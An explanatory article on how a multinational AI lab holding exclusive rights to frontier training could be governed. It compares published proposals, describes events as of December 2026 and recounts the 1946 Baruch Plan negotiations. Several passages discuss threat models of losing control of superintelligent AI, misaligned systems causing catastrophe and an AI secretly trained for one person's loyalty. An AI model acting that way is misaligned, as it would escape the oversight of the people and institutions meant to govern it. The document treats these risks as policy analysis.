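# How a Joint International AI Lab with Exclusive Rights to Frontier Development Could Be Governed

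## What is a joint international AI lab with exclusive rights?

A joint international AI lab with exclusive rights is a proposed laboratory that would build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Several states would own and oversee it under an agreement, and they would forbid anyone else within their borders to do frontier development, which means training AI systems at or beyond the most capable level reached so far. Researchers have published designs of this kind since 2023. As of December 2026, no state has set up such a lab, and private companies still lead frontier development.

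A joint lab and exclusive rights could each exist without the other. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to a group of states, but no treaty stops a government from building a larger accelerator of its own. States could also agree to halt frontier development without opening a lab. Combining the two gives the lab a legal monopoly that its members must enforce, because only a government with jurisdiction over a company or its computers can stop that company from training a model. The lab's rights are therefore exclusive only within the signatory states, though those states can put pressure on others.

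The lab's monopoly also makes its internal rules more important. Today, a government that dislikes one AI company's decisions can turn to another company. It would have no alternative to a lab with exclusive rights, so whoever controls the lab's decisions would control which advanced systems exist and who may use them.

### Basic terms

An AI model starts with a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The run adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so someone who steals the weights doesn't need to repeat the training run. Running a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a developer that has trained one capable AI assistant can run many copies at once (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues,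 2024, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*).

Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that training its successor GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of top-end chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

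Installations that large are hard to hide, which is one reason most proposals for restricting AI start from computing power. Another is that a regulator can know the planned FLOP before a run begins, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. But as developers' methods improve, a given level of performance takes less computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the amount needed falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had taken 10²⁵ two years earlier, and a ban with a fixed threshold would gradually allow the systems its drafters wanted to stop.

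Deployment means putting a trained model to use. Outside deployment gives customers or the public access to the model, while inside deployment means that the lab's own staff use it, for instance to write code or help build the next model. A model can matter a good deal before its release, when rules that cover only public releases would not apply to it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

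Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. Cass-Beggs and colleagues use the term for human-level performance on most or all cognitive tasks, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that greatly outperform people on them. The philosopher Will MacAskill sets a stricter standard in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), requiring AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The definition would have legal effects under MacAskill's draft treaty, an interim arrangement that must give way to a permanent one within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on whether AGI has arrived.

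### The range of designs

Five designs show how much proposals differ. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single lab for the whole world. The draft convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, written at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would create five new institutions, including a joint lab. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global communications satellite network. Ho and colleagues describe a shared project that would start without exclusive rights, as does Belfield.

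| Design | Who would belong | What only the lab may do | What it settles about decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Every state that wishes, perhaps with the US and China in the lead | Train models above a limit on computing power | No governing body, no voting rule |
| Draft convention, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A core group first, eventually all states | Build and run very high-risk AI | Five institutions with separate tasks, no voting rule |
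| Intelsat for AGI, published by Forethought | Nine founding states; others may buy in | Frontier training | A board, unequal votes, a stricter rule for major decisions |
| Frontier AI Collaborative, by Ho and colleagues | Governments and private partners | Nothing | A public-private partnership |
| Allied partnership, by Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | Nothing at first; other projects join late | US leadership |

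### Three proposals with exclusive rights

Under MAGIC, the plainest case, signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out the computers most AI developers use, to refuse any training run above a set amount of computation. The governments would also check on one another's enforcement. Later they would track AI chips and withhold them from states that did not join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they expected to lower as training methods improved. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already used twenty times that amount, so the ban would have stopped companies from training another model on that scale.

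The lab would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023. Researchers would try to make these provably safe, move on to slightly stronger ones if they succeeded, and stop if they did not. The facility would be cut off from the internet and located on neutral ground, possibly in Singapore. The paper also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs instead of a single one.

Hausenloy and colleagues say almost nothing about who would take these decisions. They don't name anyone to judge whether a model has been proven safe, though the rest of their plan depends on that decision. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, restates the plan and would let development go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have found it safe and beneficial, but it gives no procedure for when the leaders and the experts disagree. MAGIC's one idea with consequences for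 governance is to let many states join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research, because wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. Most members would then be giving up a technology in favour of a lab whose work they could not see for themselves.

CIGI's draft convention draws the boundary by risk. It sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible risk to global public safety need no common rules, and each state may regulate them as it likes.
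- Systems with manageable risk require a licence, which national authorities can issue under shared global standards.
- Systems with tolerable risk may exist only in the joint lab, which would both develop and run them.
- Systems with unacceptable risk are off limits to everyone, the joint lab included, until better safeguards exist.

This monopoly is broader than MAGIC's because the third tier also covers running systems. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw member states eventually deploying the lab's general-purpose systems themselves, once these had proved controllable. Under the CIGI draft, a system must stay inside the lab for as long as it is in the third tier, though outsiders could benefit from what it produces.

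The scope of the lab's monopoly would change with the evidence. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would expect few systems, if any, to fall into the third tier, so little would be reserved for the lab. If AI advanced fast and nobody could reliably control it, many of the most advanced systems would belong in the lab, and the lab itself would refrain from training the strongest models it could. Under the draft, regulators should use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates when scientists disagree about a system's risk. This rule would move systems out of private hands whenever the science was unsettled, which at present is most of the time.

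Under the draft, a scientific commission would assess risk. An agency would write the standards, monitor compliance and recommend whether the lab may build a given system, and a political council would authorise it. A separate adjudicator would settle disputes. This structure is much more developed than MAGIC's, and it separates the people who want to build a system from those who approve it. The draft does not say how many votes each state would have on the council, or what majority an authorisation needs. CIGI returned to the lab itself in October 2025 with *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which covers the lab's functions, security and response to emergencies. It models the lab's governance on laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens and compares the lab with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project".

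MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI is narrower in membership and far more specific. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. China could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the equity and restricted access to the models, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The US would hold 52% of the votes, and major decisions would have a stricter voting rule. Of the three proposals, only this one gives enough detail to work out who would win a vote. MacAskill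 calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

MacAskill also requires a weaker form of exclusivity. The project would need at least a short-term monopoly, which could be de facto rather than legal, mainly so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. The MAGIC proposal justifies its ban on the grounds that some systems are too dangerous for anyone to train outside a controlled facility, even if the project has no competitors. A monopoly of a few years might therefore be enough for MacAskill's purpose, but MAGIC's would require exclusivity for as long as the danger lasts.

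### Designs with weaker exclusivity or none

Ho and colleagues, whose team included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divide the functions that MAGIC combines between separate bodies. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI or spread access to it, mainly for societies that the commercial market serves badly. They compare it to Gavi, the partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. A separate body would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. Because no developer would have to stop building advanced AI, the Collaborative could fail without great harm to anyone, and its internal votes would matter less than MAGIC's. However, the systems worth sharing may also be useful as weapons, which limits how widely the Collaborative could share them.

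Belfield's allied partnership sits in between. It would begin with an agreement on a pilot project between the US, its allies and companies, then run the pilot and raise investment based on the results. It would "fold in remaining projects" only in the fourth of five phases, and agreements with adversaries would come last. The partnership would therefore gain exclusive rights, or something close to them, at the end of a process that states could abandon at any point. A companion treaty would put pressure on states to take part by barring those without approved regulation of frontier AI from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is workable because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers in the world. The argument assumes that AI capability will keep depending on very large amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case would be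 much weaker if it did not.

Some proposals for shared labs would have the lab compete with other frontier developers instead of giving it exclusive rights. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) urge the two powers to back the world's best lab together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", states that would protect their sovereignty and competitiveness by pooling resources to produce frontier models. Such a lab has to attract talent and money by being good, and its members can leave for a competitor if they dislike how it is run.

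### The situation in December 2026

Governments have done less than AI companies have asked. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of several rival companies supported the general direction. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's essay.

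On 30 November the companies asked again, within hours of one another. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. In VandeHei and Allen's summary, Congress could require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. It could also restrict internal deployment by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and it could let the government block training runs and releases. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic had by then postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January.

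OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, with proof of safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

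These requests would leave frontier development with the companies. They resemble the second tier of CIGI's draft, licensed private development, with a power to forbid that is similar to the fourth. They include nothing like the third tier, work that only a shared lab may do. Burnham's pact comes closest to an international agreement, but a principle of human control does not by itself determine who may build frontier systems.

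Even the milder measures have met resistance in Washington. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Exclusive rights would face a different version of that complaint, because large companies would also have to stop frontier development or work for the lab.

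## Why give one lab exclusive rights, and what speaks against it?

The case for exclusive rights depends on four connected claims. A lab without rivals has nobody to race. Without a race, it can pause when its systems become dangerous. One organisation is easier to guard against theft than many. And if several states own the lab, no single government controls what it builds. If one of these claims fails, the others can fail too. For example, if a spy steals the lab's model weights, the lab soon has a rival again.

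### Racing and pausing

In MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, the main benefit of a monopoly is time. MacAskill thinks AI systems may at some point take over AI research, with each generation building a better one much faster than people could. MacAskill believes that pausing for even a few months at a time during this "intelligence explosion" could be hugely valuable. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the proposal with MacAskill's footnotes, argues that a month's delay once AI systems can do research allows more safety work than a month's delay today, because the lab can then put far more labour into safety than it could ever hire. MacAskill would even accept reaching AGI earlier if the developers could then stop and start as they chose.

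A close competitor takes away the time a developer needs to add safeguards. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a developer that stops to add them may lose to one that cares less about safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the same reasoning to the US and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Either country could lose the race, the race could start a war, and both could skimp on safety until people lost control of the technology.

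However, ending competition between companies may achieve less than it seems to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all Western AGI projects merged. Regulation could slow a race between several companies, while teams inside a single project might still race one another. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A monopoly therefore has a smaller advantage over several well-regulated companies than over companies racing without regulation.

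The lab might not pause even if it could, because its members would have paid for it and would be waiting for the medical, economic and military benefits. If they had founded it to beat China, slowing down at the critical moment would be politically harder, even with a longer lead.

### Security

A merged project would have fewer security systems for thieves to attack, and it could spend more on each. But some weaknesses grow with size, such as having more employees and buildings to secure, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones. It would also be a more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought's 2024 paper concludes that merging would do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would have more reason to try.

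International ownership adds further security problems. Bostrom asks how a lab could prevent espionage if its staff came from all over the world, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection. MacAskill also lists the larger number of participants as a security drawback. The lab might also be spread across several sites, since MacAskill would put half of its data centres in the US and the rest in other founding member countries.

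### Shared ownership

Each extra member makes theft easier but may make it harder for one government to take over. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates the second effect with what it calls a very simplified model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian aims. If one leader controls the project, the risk of autocracy is 20%. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

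Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the leaders' aims are independent, but political movements and crises often cross borders. If there were a 5% chance of a common cause turning all the leaders authoritarian at once, adding members could not bring the risk below 5%. The value of *n* also depends on the voting rule. In MacAskill's design, a simple majority settles ordinary decisions and the US holds 52% of the votes, so *n* is one for those decisions.

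### If a major power stays outside

All of this is harder if China does not join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If a joint lab started with that lead and China kept training, the lab could pause for at most seven months in total before China caught up, and theft would shorten that time.

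Pooling the members' computers might lengthen the lead, which would make it safer to slow down later. But China could respond by merging its own AI projects, trying harder to steal the lab's models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that a merger would intensify the race, though China might lack the computing power to keep up.

US export controls aim to limit China's access to that power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending the administration's policy, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its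 own chips.

The lab would not know exactly how long its lead was. As Rendall and colleagues observe, AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of missiles or aircraft, so two rivals can each believe they are ahead. The weaker side might also use force, because, as Goldstein and Salib argue, a country falling behind has a strong incentive to attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. A joint lab that united America's allies and excluded China could look more threatening to Beijing than any single company does.

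MacAskill proposes making it tolerable for countries to stay out of the joint lab. Those that stopped frontier training would receive a share of the profits and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. However, they would have to trust this commitment even though the lab might soon be strong enough to break it.

The United States and China have not come close to discussing shared AI development. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also said that American labs must keep their lead, as the best defence against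 dangerous Chinese models. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, a Western attempt at a monopoly could prompt China to start racing.

Members would also want a way out if an outsider caught up. Finke studies treaties that cap the size of training runs, and imagines a lagging state acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. A joint lab's treaty would face the same problem. If the notice period were longer than an outsider needed to build a data centre, members would still be bound while their lead disappeared.

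### The first AGI developer as a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar think the first organisation to build AGI could in effect become a world government without anyone planning it. Their argument assumes that developers can solve alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. The organisation must then write a model specification, which sets out how its AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. The most obvious choice is to give the governing board the final say, including the power to change the specification. The board would then control the AGI and any systems it built.

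If an intelligence explosion followed, the lab could gain what MacAskill and Hadshar call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The lab alone would decide whether to hand power back, for example by publishing its model weights.

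MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government is much stronger at the start and can take it over. A national project has no stronger authority above it, though other states could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A joint lab would face the weakest outside checks, since its members might include every country in the chip supply chain and few strong states would remain outside. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a joint lab because they expect its members to check one another, so their argument depends on the lab's internal rules providing the checks that outside powers no longer could.

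An ordinary international agency depends on its members for money and enforcement, so they can get bad rules corrected by withholding either. After an intelligence explosion, members of the joint lab might no longer have that leverage. A voting rule that diplomats chose to settle a dispute about investment could then determine who controls the most powerful AI systems. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding duty to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. But whoever gained most from the temporary rules would have the least reason to give them up, so the duty would need to remain enforceable after the intelligence explosion.

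They also want democracies, rather than all countries, to run the lab, partly because the US would probably refuse to give up so much power to a global body. They also cite a survey in which, by their count, 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Survey attitudes are weak evidence of how a government would behave on the lab's board. MacAskill and Hadshar say they hold all these recommendations weakly.

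How seriously to take the scenario depends on how fast and how concentrated progress would be. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

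MacAskill has also become more hesitant about a joint lab. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill now considers it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Both changes make a joint lab less necessary.

### Objections to a monopoly

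Forethought's 2024 paper opposes a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, since the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. Fewer independent experts could check whether someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to one person. The project would also grow closer to the US government, leaving fewer separate centres of power. Belfield, who favours an allied partnership, concedes that it would reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

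Two kinds of safeguard could limit the damage. Many companies could adapt the lab's models and compete to sell access to them, and the founders could restrict the lab's own powers, for instance by forbidding it to lobby or invest in media. According to the paper, both are weaker than competition between labs, because a company with competitors has to share its products to survive, while a monopoly shares them only as long as the policy lasts. Joint ownership partly answers this objection, since the paper discusses a project tied to one government. Several governments could defend the safeguards against one that wanted to drop them, if the voting rules allowed it.

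Slow decisions are a second worry. MacAskill fears that bureaucracy could make a joint lab fall behind its competitors, or handle a dangerous system incompetently. A full monopoly would remove the first danger, because the lab would have no competitors, but a system that is escaping control would still require a quick response. Bostrom compares rapid AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgement. MacAskill tries to save time by having companies do the development and by leaving most decisions to a simple majority. The US holds that majority, so the gain in speed comes from giving one state more control.

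A monopoly might also produce fewer new ideas. If the lab's managers overlooked a promising method, nobody else could legally test it at the frontier, and the method might be one that made AI safer. Supporters can reply that the lab would have more money and computing power than any company, and that smaller models would remain open to everyone, but neither point fully answers the objection.

A single lab would be a single point of failure, because a mistake in its only specification would reach every system built on it. In a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay, a reader named Ebenezer Dukakis argues that global governance should be able to survive many failures at once, especially failures with a common cause. Whether several labs would be safer depends on the kind of failure. Competition protects against errors that others have time to notice and correct. For example, if one lab's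 AI gives bad advice, customers can turn to another's. A monopoly is better suited to errors that nobody could reverse, because if a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone, each additional lab adds another chance of disaster. If five labs each had an independent 10% risk of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 41%.

### The case for building nothing yet

Some researchers reject both a single lab and several competing ones, because international ownership does not make a superintelligent system controllable if nobody knows how to control it. The MAGIC proposal would forbid large training runs everywhere except in its own lab. A critic can reply that if runs above the limit are too dangerous for a company, they are also too dangerous for the lab.

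In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. They want governments to first create an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and later use it for a halt that could last decades. They rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low under a halt, and the risks of lost control and misuse as high under lightly regulated private development. These ratings are judgements that depend on the view that alignment is very hard.

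Draft treaties would make a halt legally binding. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bars parties from developing superintelligence or allowing work that materially advances towards it. Nobody knows how close to superintelligence such work can safely come, so the ban begins well before the danger point.

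Goldstein and Salib consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up frontier AI loses new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would delay these benefits and be difficult to achieve, that a government might abuse the off switch for authoritarian ends, and that a halt is not a complete strategy. Development might later resume in a single collaborative project similar to CERN.

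A joint lab and a halt could therefore follow one another, and much of the disagreement is about when to stop. MacAskill wants to continue until AI systems can do safety research and then pause, because those systems would make the pause productive. Barnett and Scher would stop earlier because they doubt that developers could safely get that far. Someone must also decide when a halt ends. None of the weapons and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke's own proposed treaty would cap training runs without stopping AI development, and Finke recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period. An organisation founded at the start of that period would then specify the conditions under which development could safely go further. An expert council could judge whether developers had met those conditions, though governments might disagree with its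 view of the risk and resent the loss of control. The same dispute could arise in a joint lab over when to end a pause.

### Who would decide under the alternatives

Each alternative to a joint lab with exclusive rights puts the decisions in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to build and release | What a government that disagreed could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment, by Bostrom | A company's board and shareholders, with a veto for the host government | Buy shares, restrict sales at home, or lobby the host |
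| US-China lab, by Goldstein and Salib | The two governments, by a procedure still to be designed | Develop models of its own |
| Bridge-power partnership, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | Leave, and use American or Chinese models |
| Regulated private firms | Each company, within its government's rules | Turn to another company, or regulate at home |
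| International halt | Nobody, until the parties agree to resume | Refuse to resume, or withdraw if the treaty allows |

Bostrom's model is the closest to present practice. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, probably the US, could block unsafe products or stop development, but would promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom hopes that foreign investors, including powerful people in rival countries, would have reasons to protect the companies instead of racing against them or sabotaging them. The host could grant exclusive rights by licensing only one company, but Bostrom takes no position on whether it should.

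Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a purely American project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone holds the same to 1 when one person holds everything. If all Americans had equal influence over AGI and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and it concerns ownership more than control. Bostrom's example includes shares with one vote each and others, partly for founders, with 1,000 votes each. If 1% of all shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes.

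Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, that rival powers would probably continue their own projects, and that most of the tax revenue would go to the host. Regulators might be too slow for a rapid takeoff, so much would depend on the character of the people in charge. An intergovernmental lab might also seem more legitimate, and China might be more willing to close its own projects for such a lab than for an American company. Bostrom thinks the model's advantage is that governments could start on it immediately, without waiting for a treaty.

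Goldstein and Salib would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so sharing it would let both countries keep pace. They recognise that a promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could secretly build a better model. They would therefore make the joint lab the best in the world, so that access to its products guarantees a place at the frontier. But either government could still secretly improve its copy of the shared model, and without inspections or a ban on outside training, the other might not find out.

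The proposal describes coordination as difficult and calls an equal division of the computers that run the models perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan. Current US policy conflicts with such a division, as the chip restrictions of November 2026 show. The proposal also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the lab's two owners, neither of which could outvote the other if they held equal power.

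The Oxford blueprint is a plan for countries that lack the resources of the US or China. Charles Martinet and colleagues suggest a few core facilities, shared costs and benefits, and managers independent enough to act quickly. Founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Martinet and colleagues concede that such countries cannot match American or Chinese investment in the short term, and that in practice they would depend on American chips. In October 2025 the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies together had about 7% as much AI computing power as the US.

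Martinet and colleagues rely instead on better methods and on talent, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That count includes people who left those countries long ago and might return, so it overstates how many are available now. The partnership would protect its members from dependence on foreign models, but it would do little to create time for a pause because other developers could carry on.

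Forethought's 2024 paper tentatively prefers regulated private firms to a merger. A central body could approve any large increase in capability while the companies continued to compete. Governments could also limit the leading company's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models. MacAskill and Hadshar object that a private AGI might end up serving a chief executive, and that a government would probably seize the project anyway, in haste and without allies.

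The 2024 paper concedes that good regulation is hard and that several companies might be impossible to secure. Its preference for several projects partly reflects a judgement that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which leads it to give more weight to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who shares Barnett and Scher's estimate of the danger from misaligned AI would give that danger more weight instead. The paper is less confident about the number of projects than about its claim that the gap between a good and a bad version of a single project is much wider than the gap between having one project and having several.

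## How have states shared control of a powerful technology before?

In 1946 the United States proposed giving one international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused and the body was never created. From 1964 the US and its allies jointly owned Intelsat, the satellite network, under rules that first gave the US a majority of the votes and later took it away. CERN has run a shared physics laboratory since 1954 with one vote per country. Of the three, only the nuclear body would have handled anything as dangerous as frontier AI.

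### Atomic energy: what the authority would have owned

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The US was then the only country with atomic bombs. That spring, Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power corporation, proposed an "Atomic Development Authority". Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces their design.

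The Authority would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and nobody else could have mined or refined them. It would also have owned all the reactors and separation plants that could make bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Governments and companies could have done safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. The drafters wanted to keep this licensed field as broad as possible so that the Authority would have no more power than security required.

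The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued for giving an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly, mainly because this would make cheating easier to detect. If every country may run reactors for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out what each reactor is really for. If only the Authority may run them, any other reactor is a violation, whatever its owner intends. A ban on frontier training outside a joint lab would help inspectors in the same way, but less. Few people had an innocent reason to build a uranium separation plant, whereas a large data centre may be running existing models for customers, so an inspector would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

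The Authority would also have done research on atomic explosives, mainly to stay better informed than any government. New discoveries might make safe work dangerous, and the Authority could move the boundary between the two only if it learned of those discoveries first. Someone would have to approve each change, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report names three candidates: the member governments, a UN body such as the Security Council, and the Authority's own officials. The report leaves the choice to later negotiations.

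The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered how to respond if a host country seized the Authority's nuclear plants. The Authority could not have defended them against the host country's army, and a UN guard would have been a token. The report therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have had plants of their own to turn to, and a year or more to respond before the offender could make enough bombs to affect a war. A government that seized a data centre with a copy of the joint lab's model weights could run the model straight away, without the year or more needed to make the bombs.

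### Baruch's penalties and the veto

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the American plan, spoke to the Commission on 14 June 1946. The speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the earlier design and added punishment. Countries would agree in advance on severe penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
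- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing the Authority's plants or property;
- interfering with its work;
- running dangerous projects without its licence.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each have vetoed their own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations.

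One reason was that a country could build a bomb quickly if it seized one of the Authority's plants. Baruch estimated that it might have one within 12 months, and much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He told the delegates that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". The other reason was that no country would give up a winning weapon in return for words alone, so a guarantee that any great power could cancel would not have persuaded the US to disarm.

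Removing the veto would have changed who could authorise a punishment but not who could carry it out, and punishing the Soviet Union against its will could still have meant war. The Acheson-Lilienthal design had avoided this difficulty because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, it relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. A seizure would have been obvious, and each government could then have decided how to protect itself. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates applauded Baruch's speech and then told one another in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

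The order of the steps was as contentious as the voting. The US would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working. It would also have released its technical knowledge in stages. Other countries would have admitted the Authority's surveyors and handed over their mines while the US still had its bombs. Baruch's outline left open who would decide when control was adequate.

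### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order. According to a press report of the time, National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Since only the US had any stocks, the treaty would have disarmed it first and left control until afterwards. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet’s Proposal* (1946) objected that the plan offered no inspection or sanctions unless approved by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

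The United States and the Soviet Union agreed more about punishment than their speeches suggested. In February 1947, according to a United Nations record of a Security Council debate, Gromyko called the need to punish violators "undoubtedly correct". But the Soviet Union would not accept a procedure that let other states order punishment over its objection. Its delegates argued that abolishing the veto would violate the UN Charter, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

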